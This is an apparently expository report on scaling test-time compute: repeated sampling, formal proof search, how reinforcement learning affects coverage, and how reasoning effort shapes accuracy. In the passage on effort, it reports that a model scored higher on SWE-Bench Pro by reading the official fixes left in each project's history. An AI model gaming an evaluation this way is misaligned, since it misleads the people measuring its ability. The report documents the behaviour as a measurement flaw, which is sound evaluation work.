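Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether judged by the answer key or by the readers, but the gap between the two persisted at every budget. False positives were more common on harder problems. They were also more common in the Llama models than in the mathematics models, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

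Accepting wrong answers distorted coverage more than the accuracy of a single selected answer, because one lucky sample is enough to count a problem as covered. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would cover 23% of its problems in 256 attempts. Wang and colleagues found a large gap on AIME between coverage and the accuracy of the sample that a reward model chose. The gap was noticeably smaller when the readers graded the samples. Some of the problems that selection seems to get wrong despite a correct answer among the samples were never properly solved.

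A correct answer reached by flawed reasoning is a problem for someone who needs a proof or wants to train another model on the solution, but not for someone who needs only the number. The standard was also strict, since it counted a skipped calculation as a flaw even if the model could have done it. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length.

### Searching with a proof checker

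Formal proofs almost remove the problem. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof, so f is practically zero and c/(c + f) is practically 1 on any correctly stated problem that the model can solve at all. But a Lean file can contain a placeholder for a missing step or an extra assumption, so serious evaluations also use a second tool that compares the finished proof with the original statement and rejects proofs that contain either.

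Even with an almost perfect checker, coverage still climbs slowly with more samples. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) reports that BFS-Prover proved 70.8% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, with a budget of about 2.46 million samples per problem. The model in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) proved 93.0% with 2,048 attempts, about 1/1,200 of that budget. BFS-Prover missed the remaining 29% because it was very unlikely to write those proofs, and false positives had little to do with it.

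Later systems read Lean's error messages and repair their proofs, which changes how much they can prove with a given budget. The model in *Seed-Prover* (2025) could prove one problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad with modest refinement, but needed 8,192 attempts without it. Its successor, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), solved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate competition. The number solved rose roughly log-linearly with compute, up to about ten GPU-days per problem. *OProver* (2026) reports that on five benchmarks, each doubling of the budget added less than the one before. The gains shrank quickly on MiniF2F, where few problems were left to prove, and more slowly on PutnamBench.

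The most informative recent curves come from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta. In its system, one model works on a single Lean file, editing it, reading the compiler's errors, searching a library of known theorems and submitting candidate proofs. If the checker rejects a proof, the model summarises its findings and continues until it succeeds or reaches a spending cap. One successful attempt ran for 95 hours, and another produced a proof of 7,124 lines.

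On PutnamBench, the system solved 670 of the 672 problems with GPT-5.5 in a single run. Repeated attempts then solved the last two, and the curve stopped rising because no problems were left. The average cost was about $18 per problem over the whole benchmark.

A harder test consists of 100 research-level statements that mathematicians have already settled. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system proved 66 of them at a cap of $25 per problem and 73 at $150, and the curve was still rising at the end of the tested range. That is about nine more proofs for each tenfold increase in the cap. At that rate the system would prove 82 at $1,500, but the estimate rests on a difference of seven problems in a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78 in the same system, so at least five more of the statements were provable.

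Moalla and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on five Erdős problems, which were open questions in mathematics. A single long attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Taking the best of three shorter attempts cost $202 for at least the same success rate. At larger budgets, repeated shorter attempts reached higher success rates than a single long one.

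The success rate was far lower on open problems chosen more broadly. The system with GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of 236 statements listed as open. The checker guarantees that those eight proofs are valid, but it doesn't show how many of the other statements a larger budget would solve.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker compares a proof with a formal statement that somebody wrote, usually by translating a problem from ordinary language. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof of the formal statement still passes, even though it doesn't settle the intended problem. Moalla and colleagues' system found several such errors by proving that the formal statements were false. One of these statements was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem about three-dimensional spaces, that left out a hypothesis. Most of the faulty statements have since been corrected.

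In the formula, a mistranslated problem has c = 0, so every accepted proof is a false positive and the limit is zero instead of 100%. A missing hypothesis can make a hard conjecture easy to refute, so mistranslated problems may also be among the first that a search appears to settle. The Seed-Prover 1.5 team removed at least three mistranslated Erdős problems before testing its system, and warned of significant errors in a combinatorics benchmark that it used anyway.

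## Limits set by the model and by the benchmark

Even with a perfect checker, coverage may be limited because the model can't solve some of the problems or because the benchmark marks right answers wrong, as happens with mistranslated theorems. Lucky guesses raise coverage above the share of problems the model can solve.

### Zero successes in 10,000 attempts

All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, although Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 programs from each model for each of the 140 problems. These results don't establish that Pythia's ceiling on this benchmark is 0%.

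If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of N straight failures is (1 − p)^N. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/N, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A higher success rate would produce N straight failures less than 5% of the time, so N failures show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/N. For 10,000 failures, the bound is one success in about 3,300 attempts.

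| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10,000 samples | Chance of a success in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,300 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 63% |
| Zero | 100% | 0% |

A run of 10,000 failures can hardly distinguish the last three rows, yet they imply completely different results at a million samples.

Even pooled across all problems, each Pythia model's 1.4 million failures show only that its average success rate is below about 2.1 in a million. If every problem had exactly that rate, coverage would still reach 88% at a million samples per problem. This is an extreme case, but the failures alone don't rule it out.

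More failed samples lower the upper bound on a problem's success rate but never bring it to zero. Ruling out a success rate of one in a million takes about three million failures. Counting failures therefore can't establish the share of problems the model can never solve, which sets the ceiling on coverage in Bay and Yearick's theorem.

Sometimes the test procedure shows that a problem is impossible. Brown and colleagues cut off Lean proofs at 200 tokens, so a theorem with no proof that short had a success rate of exactly zero.

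### Coverage before and after reinforcement learning

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This can raise pass@1 a lot, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that this training often fails to raise coverage at large budgets and can lower it.

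They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained this way, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with few samples, but the original "base" models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

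Longer training widened the gap. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Coverage at 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered coverage by 4.4 points. Part of the early gain in pass@1 may have come from better formatting, since the base model had no worked examples and often formatted its answers badly.

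The pattern did not hold in all of their own data. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three ended slightly above the base model's coverage on these problems, and all six did on 500 MATH problems, where coverage was already 96%. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found higher accuracy without better coverage in two smaller models.

Pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions because they depend on different problems. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it within 256. If training lowers the rate to once in 10,000, that chance falls to 2.5%, but pass@1 on that problem falls by only 1 point, which a gain on an easier problem can easily outweigh.

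Training does little to preserve the model's ability to solve hard problems. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores each answer relative to the others in a group of answers to the same problem. If all of them are wrong, they get the same score, and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With eight answers per group, this happens 92% of the time on a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts. Training also makes the model's answers less varied. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the lost coverage to borderline problems on which the model commits to a wrong answer.

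In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that coverage credits right answers with flawed reasoning. They had a language model judge the reasoning, and counted a problem as solved only if at least one sample had both a right answer and sound reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every budget up to 1,024 samples. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

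This weakens the case that training narrows what a model can solve, but the judge is an imperfect verifier, and a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts even one of 1,024 samples. Yue and colleagues had also read the solutions to the AIME problems that each model solved least often. They found sound reasoning for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one, so the base model was not merely guessing. Training on final answers does not guarantee sound reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which such training raised accuracy about as much when the model gave no reasoning as when it did.

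### Which crossovers hold up

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) is the strongest later test. Neighbouring points on a coverage curve reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each budget can't establish that two curves cross. Yang compared each model with its base model problem by problem, and counted a crossover only if there was evidence that the model led at some small budget and trailed at a larger one. Nine public models were tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for multiple comparisons. The curves of the four models that Yue and colleagues had also used all visibly crossed those of their base models, at between 25 and 74 samples, but only one of these crossovers was significant before the correction.

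The token limit could also create or hide a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%, and their curves did not cross. The curves did cross at 32,000 tokens, where the base model could finish most of its answers.

Yang then tested four models, including DeepScaleR, with the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. In a separate experiment, versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, were trained and then tested on 3,000 problems. The table gives each trained model's coverage minus that of its base model, in percentage points.

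| Trained model | Difference at 1 sample | Budget where the curves cross (95% range) | Difference at largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | 22 (11–61) | −2.0 at 128 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | 25 (12–63) | −2.1 at 128 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | 15 (not significant) | −0.1 at 128 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | none | +0.8 at 128 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning | +23 | 178 (95–791) | −0.6 at 4,096 |
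| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on written solutions | +12 | none | +0.8 at 4,096 |

Some crossovers are real, but they are small and depend on the model. ProRL was one of the two models with a clear crossover on the competition problems, although its developers had argued that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. The reinforcement-learning row shows one of four versions trained this way. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 samples. At the final budget of 4,096 samples, they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, a deficit that was not significant on its own.

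Only a few problems caused the loss. In 128 attempts at each of the 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR's base model solved 33 that the trained version never solved, while the trained version solved 12 that the base model missed. On the 33 lost problems, typically more than half of the trained model's answers were the same wrong answer. Training made some hard problems easier and others harder. ProRL's base model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

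*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theorem that could reconcile the conflicting results. Under its assumptions, a crossover occurs exactly when the losses from training extend into a dense tail of very hard problems.

Training can also make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some initially unsolved problems became solvable within 256 samples, but that a larger number stopped being solvable as training continued. Cai and colleagues gave the model 20 solutions written by a teacher model in each of three rounds before continuing with reinforcement learning. Coverage at 256 samples rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

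The five base models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately, and the new training made 226 of them solvable. Some of these gains may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem on average once in 256 attempts has a 37% chance of missing it in 256 samples. But chance would also make some solved problems appear unsolved, and only 38 changed in that direction. The teacher's solutions probably contributed a great deal to the gains. Yue and colleagues likewise found much higher coverage in a model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

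A coverage curve measured before training may therefore not describe the model afterwards, and a lead at small budgets may not last at larger ones. Yang used 256 samples per problem to predict the differences at 4,096 samples. For the four reinforcement-learning versions, Yang predicted crossovers at 196 to 321 samples, close to the measured 178 to 234. At 4,096 samples, however, Yang predicted that one of these versions would lead by 1.2 points, but it was 0.3 points behind. Yang also predicted that the version trained on written solutions would be 0.3 points behind, but it was 0.8 points ahead. The 90% intervals contained every measured value but were about 6 points wide, because 256 samples can hardly distinguish a success rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

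### Wrong answer keys and unreliable tests

In one GSM8K problem, a gambler bets on three horse races. He loses $5, wins $11, then loses one and a half times his winnings, or $16.50. His average loss per race is $3.50, but the answer key lists $3 because of a calculation that mistakenly puts the last loss at $15. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the listed answer in 10,000 attempts. This was the only one of the 128 problems it failed, so its measured coverage stopped at 99.2%. The weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes answered $3 and was marked correct.

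A ceiling one point below a perfect score hardly matters to someone comparing models. It can mislead a forecaster, though, because a mislabelled problem looks like an extremely hard one, and the hardest problems determine the forecast at large budgets.

CodeContests has a more common fault, which is that its tests can reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the dataset labels correct. Of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had at least one that failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one. In other cases, some automatically generated test inputs break the rules in the problem statement.

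Coverage can still exceed 71%, because other correct programs may pass. If only one in 20 correct programs prints the expected output, a model that solves the problem in 2% of attempts will be scored as solving it in 0.1%, and will need 20 times as many samples to reach the same coverage. The faulty tests cap coverage only if they reject every correct program the model can write.

Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, can raise or lower the curve. They affected 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite problems (11.3%), and on 30 of those, even the dataset's own correct solution sometimes failed. Two problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so code that doesn't sort the items can pass by luck. If a faulty patch passes 1% of the time, 250 such attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one pass.

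Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by running the tests 11 times on each patch and taking the majority result. They also repeated the analysis without the 34 problems and found a similar curve. Flaky tests therefore don't explain the rise from 15.9% to 56% on this benchmark.

### Coverage from lucky guesses

The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guesses at random has a coverage of 1 − 0.999^k after k attempts. That is 9.5% at 100 attempts, 63% at 1,000 and 99.995% at 10,000. On four-option questions, ten random guesses give 94% coverage.

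Real models don't guess uniformly. In Weaver's tests, 100 samples covered only 81% of the four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. The model kept choosing the same wrong options on some questions. Still, uniform guessing would solve about 19 of the 30 AIME problems with 1,024 samples, the same number as Yue and colleagues' trained model. Raw coverage on AIME with that many samples is therefore weak evidence of reasoning ability.

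Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by having a model answer the AIME problems without any reasoning. They removed problems it got right occasionally, in less than about 5% of attempts, and kept those it got right often, because those were probably easy. On the remaining 18 problems, the base model's curve still overtook the trained model's. They also found crossovers on programming problems, where guessing is nearly useless. Yang, however, found no significant crossover on two sets of short Python tasks.

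Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% on MATH is harder to interpret. MATH answers can be fractions or formulas, so there is no simple way to calculate how much coverage guessing alone would give. But many answers are small whole numbers, which are easier to guess correctly.

Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers by hand and found it mostly sound, but this is only limited reassurance here. They used a much stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only five of the problems had success rates of 10% or less.

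Guesses matter most on problems where correct guesses are much more common than real solutions. Suppose a model guesses the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. If it also solves the problem by sound reasoning in 10% of attempts, about 1% of its correct answers are guesses. If it does so only once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% are. Large budgets add coverage mainly on this second kind of problem, so most of the later gains can come from guesses even when a hand check at small budgets finds almost entirely sound reasoning. Gemma-2B's 7.1% on CodeContests, where each success is a program that passed a full set of tests, is probably better evidence of ability than Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH.

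## Accuracy gains from longer reasoning

Most of the curves so far came from giving a model more attempts. A reasoning model can also use more compute on a single attempt by writing a longer chain of thought before it answers. In that text, it can work out intermediate steps, check them and switch to another approach. Researchers usually plot pass@1 for these models, so users get any gain on the curve without needing a vote or a verifier.

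Developers and users can control the length of a model's reasoning in several ways. A token cap stops the reasoning at a set limit and makes the model answer. Forced continuation keeps the model reasoning when it would otherwise stop. Most commercial models offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which guides how much the model writes without fixing the length. For example, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 always thinks before answering, and the effort setting controls how deeply.

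Sun, Kwon and colleagues point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) that the same effort label can refer to different training methods. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the prompt. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, and Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. "High" is therefore not a fixed amount of compute, and such training does not guarantee that a higher setting does better on a given problem.

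### OpenAI's o1 chart

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two scatter plots of the model's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes without numbers. Accuracy rose with compute in both, and the caption read "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute".

This was a claim about one model on one exam, within the range that OpenAI had tested. OpenAI gave no formula and no forecast for larger budgets or other tests. Without numbers on the axis, nobody outside the company could work out how many points a tenfold increase in compute had bought, or check later whether the trend had continued. It could not have continued for long on this exam. o1 averaged 74% at its highest compute setting, which left at most 26 points to gain. (The 93% that o1 reached with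 1,000 re-ranked samples does not belong on this curve.)

### Ord's criticism, and a reply

The philosopher Toby Ord's essay on log-x charts, published by Forethought in January 2025, mainly targets the o1 chart. A straight line on such a chart reflects exponential growth in compute. Ord calls this the signature of brute force, in which a system keeps repeating a basic approach.

Ord compared the o1 chart with the coverage curves of Brown and colleagues, which are also nearly straight in the middle, to show how little the shape reveals. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but thought that OpenAI's data gave little evidence of it. As evidence of real progress, he wanted to see a steeper slope or a higher plateau. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. The compute needed still grows exponentially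 with search depth, but with half the exponent, so the program can search about twice as deep with the same compute.

The comparison slightly favors repeated sampling because it measures repeated sampling by coverage and o1 by pass@1. On questions whose answers can't be checked automatically, a reasoning curve is more useful than a coverage curve of the same shape.

Even if Ord is right about the shape of the curve, the next step may still be worth paying for. In the earlier example, a model scores 60% at $1 per problem and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in spending. Going from $1 to $10 costs $9 more per problem and solves 5 more problems in every hundred, so each extra correct answer costs $180. Going from $10 to $100 raises that to $1,800. That is far too much for a homework problem, but cheap for fixing a serious software fault or proving a theorem that a mathematician has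 been stuck on for months.

Falling prices also help. Ord estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year, though he warns that the algorithmic part is based on data about training and may not apply to inference. At that rate, costs fall tenfold in about 20 months, and a user of the example model on a fixed budget gains about 3 points a year. Anthropic's more recent launch charts make such calculations easier because, as claudefa.st describes, they show each model's scores as a curve against mean cost per task, from low to maximum effort.

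About a year after o1, the research group Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match its reasoning counterpart on mathematics and science tests, within a range of 1 to 100 times. Epoch AI also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, to roughly separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. About half the gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking, which used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens. This split assumes that the model is just its predecessor with reasoning training added. Around a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed practically no gain from reasoning.

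### Forcing a model to keep thinking

The o1 chart led many groups to look for a similar curve in models they could inspect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found one with a very simple method. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

They then controlled the length of the reasoning with a method they call budget forcing:

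1. If the model reaches a token limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to give its best answer so far.
2. If the model tries to stop too early, the software suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait" to the reasoning. The model carries on from there.

In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the word and corrects the answer to 3.

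The model's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose with its token limit and reached 50.0% when it stopped by itself. Forcing it to continue twice raised accuracy to 53.3%. Further forced continuations raised it to 56.7%, at an average of 7,320 thinking tokens, and the curve was flat by the sixth.

On 30 problems those scores are 15, 16 and 17 correct answers. The gain from pushing the model past its natural stopping point was therefore two problems, and the plateau after it is no better established. Results on larger tests were also modest, and depended on what the software added when it forced the model to continue:

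| Forced continuation | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH (500) | GPQA Diamond (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Twice, no word added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Twice, "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Twice, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Twice, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

When forced to continue reasoning without an added word, the model solved 14 fewer of 500 MATH problems. The effect of forced continuation therefore depends on more than the amount of extra reasoning.

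Muennighoff and colleagues identify two obstacles to extending reasoning further. A model prevented from stopping may repeat itself in a loop, and it can run out of context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. When they told the model to use up to 512 reasoning steps, 12 of the 30 AIME answers overran the window and accuracy dropped sharply. A larger window would remove the second obstacle but might not prevent loops.

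Asking the model for a certain length worked badly. It could not count its own tokens and exceeded the stated limit in most tests. When the researchers limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps.

### Why long answers are more often wrong

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't interfere with the reasoning. They sampled answers until one fit within a length limit, which took an average of 655 tries per problem at the tightest limit of 3,500 tokens. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit and let in naturally longer answers, even though forcing the same model to think longer had improved it.

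The two results are compatible, because models often write longer answers to questions they find hard. Suppose a model answers easy questions in 2,000 tokens and gets 95% right. It spends 10,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 30% right, but would get only 10% if cut off at 2,000. If half the questions are hard, capping answers at 2,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 62.5% to 52.5%. Longer thinking therefore helps this model, even though a chart of accuracy against answer length would show a drop from 95% to 30%.

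Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but not for early mistakes. An attempt that starts with a mistake takes longer because the model has to detect the mistake and backtrack. On one question that Muennighoff and colleagues inspected, the short answer went straight to the right approach, while the long one kept backtracking. Since an early mistake can cause both the extra length and the wrong answer, only an experiment that imposes the length can show what extra thinking does.

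### Tasks on which more thinking hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, measured how accuracy varies with reasoning length in two ways. Their "controlled" tests asked a model to think more or less, using either phrases such as "think harder" with a token budget or the model's built-in effort levels. Their "natural" tests drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. The controlled tests come closer to measuring the effect of extra thinking, although the models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

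The clearest results came from a trivial counting task. The prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect without reasoning, but fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning got longer, in both kinds of test. When the distractors were Python snippets instead, its accuracy in the controlled tests fell to about 80%. In their written reasoning, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors.

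In the natural tests, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, on the fruit questions with five mathematical distractors. The controlled tests showed no such pattern, so much of the fall may reflect attempts that were already going wrong. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the mathematical version, and in the controlled tests it improved with more thinking on the Python version.

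Other questions imitated famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the model has to give the number of rooms. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with larger thinking budgets because they recognised the birthday paradox and started to solve it. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because the puzzle was then harder to recognise.

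Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. With more thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it the grades of 8 or 16 other students largely fixed this, so the extra thinking reduced accuracy mainly when the model had no real grades to check its assumptions against.

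The kind of test mattered most on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. In the controlled tests, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning got longer, while most changes in o3's accuracy were within the margin of error. In the natural tests, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 were all clearly less accurate in their longer answers.

These experiments show that more thinking can make a capable model worse at an easy task, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to find such failures, and saw no similar decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. However, the performance of Li, Ming and colleagues' agents often levelled off or got worse when they were forced to use their whole budget, which suggests that the problem is not confined to trick questions.

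### Effort curves for models from 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a model's index score at each effort setting. The index combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table uses the results in the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column extends a straight line fitted to the first three settings on a logarithmic token axis.

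| Effort setting | Output tokens for the whole index | Score | Line through the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 | 51 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 56 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 | 59 |
| Maximum | 54.3 million | 57 | 66 |

The fitted line is within about a point of the results at the first three settings, but it is 9 points too high at maximum effort, which uses only about twice the largest budget in the fit. Accuracy still rose 2 points from extra high to maximum effort, which used 1.7 times the tokens and took twice as long per task.

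Artificial Analysis (2026) found a gentler curve for Claude Fable 5.1, whose score rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at maximum while using 11 times as many tokens. The model already scored 65 at extra high effort, so the last point raised the cost per task by 38%. Artificial Analysis also reports that on another version of the index, the model scored highest at extra high effort. Since the better of these two settings depends on the mix of tests, the difference between them is of little use for forecasting.

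Sun and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of eight models on four benchmarks. The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on repairs to real software.

| Test and model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
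| AIME 2026, Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, Luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, Sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected), Luna | 40.9% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 56.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected), Sol | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

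On AIME and GPQA, most of the gain came from switching reasoning on. Sol's AIME score rose from 55.3% without reasoning to 96.7% at low effort, which left almost no room for improvement. Luna, the weaker model, kept improving on all four tests up to the highest setting tested. To save money, Sun and colleagues did not test the commercial models at maximum effort.

Sol's decline on Terminal-Bench at extra high effort is weaker evidence than it looks. The model solved five new tasks and lost eight that it had solved at high effort, with only one run per task. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, models lost tasks at higher effort about as often as expected by chance.

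More reasoning effort still improves scores on some long tasks. On *Argo-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that analyse company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models gained 1.9 to 11.5 points from high to extra high effort. Some other models declined by less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error. One likely cause of those declines, also seen in s1, is that some runs filled the context window. All 65 runs that did so came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which had a shorter window than the others.

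More reasoning effort can also add little when a model already scores near the top of a test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-5.5 rose from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at extra high, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points between its lowest and highest settings. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that scores fell at the highest effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on a coding benchmark.

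A scaling curve can also be flat when nearly the whole test remains unsolved. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual tasks. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to extra high multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two tasks to nine. Claude Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost. The models misread the pictures, and reasoning longer about a misread picture did not help. On physics questions with images in *CaveBench* (2026), high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

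### What else changes with effort

Scores can rise with reasoning effort because the model finds existing answers instead of working them out. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left each project's history on the machine, sometimes including the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. The test had only 44 tasks, so it could have missed a small real gain, but most of the apparent benefit of effort probably came from looking up the fix.

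The effort setting is also a poor substitute for compute on the horizontal axis. On agent tasks that Luna could solve at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low effort. Switching off reasoning made these tasks 4.6 times as expensive.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a more extreme case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Its score in that setup rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, while the total cost fell from about $38,000 to $26,000. In a second setup, which preserved the model's earlier reasoning between steps, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, including no reasoning. The steep curve in the first setup therefore reflects the loss of earlier reasoning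 as much as the value of effort.

Where a reliable checker exists, users can vary the effort setting by task. Sun and colleagues tried each task at the lowest effort first and retried it at the highest only if the answer failed the check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest tested effort. Some of that gain comes from having a second attempt and a perfect check of the first, as in repeated sampling.

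### Looped models

A model can also do more computation before each token without writing a longer chain of thought. A looped model passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times, and the user can choose the number of passes when running it. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how the loss (the error in predicting text) changed with the number of passes.

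They found that the loss L after T loops follows

L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT)

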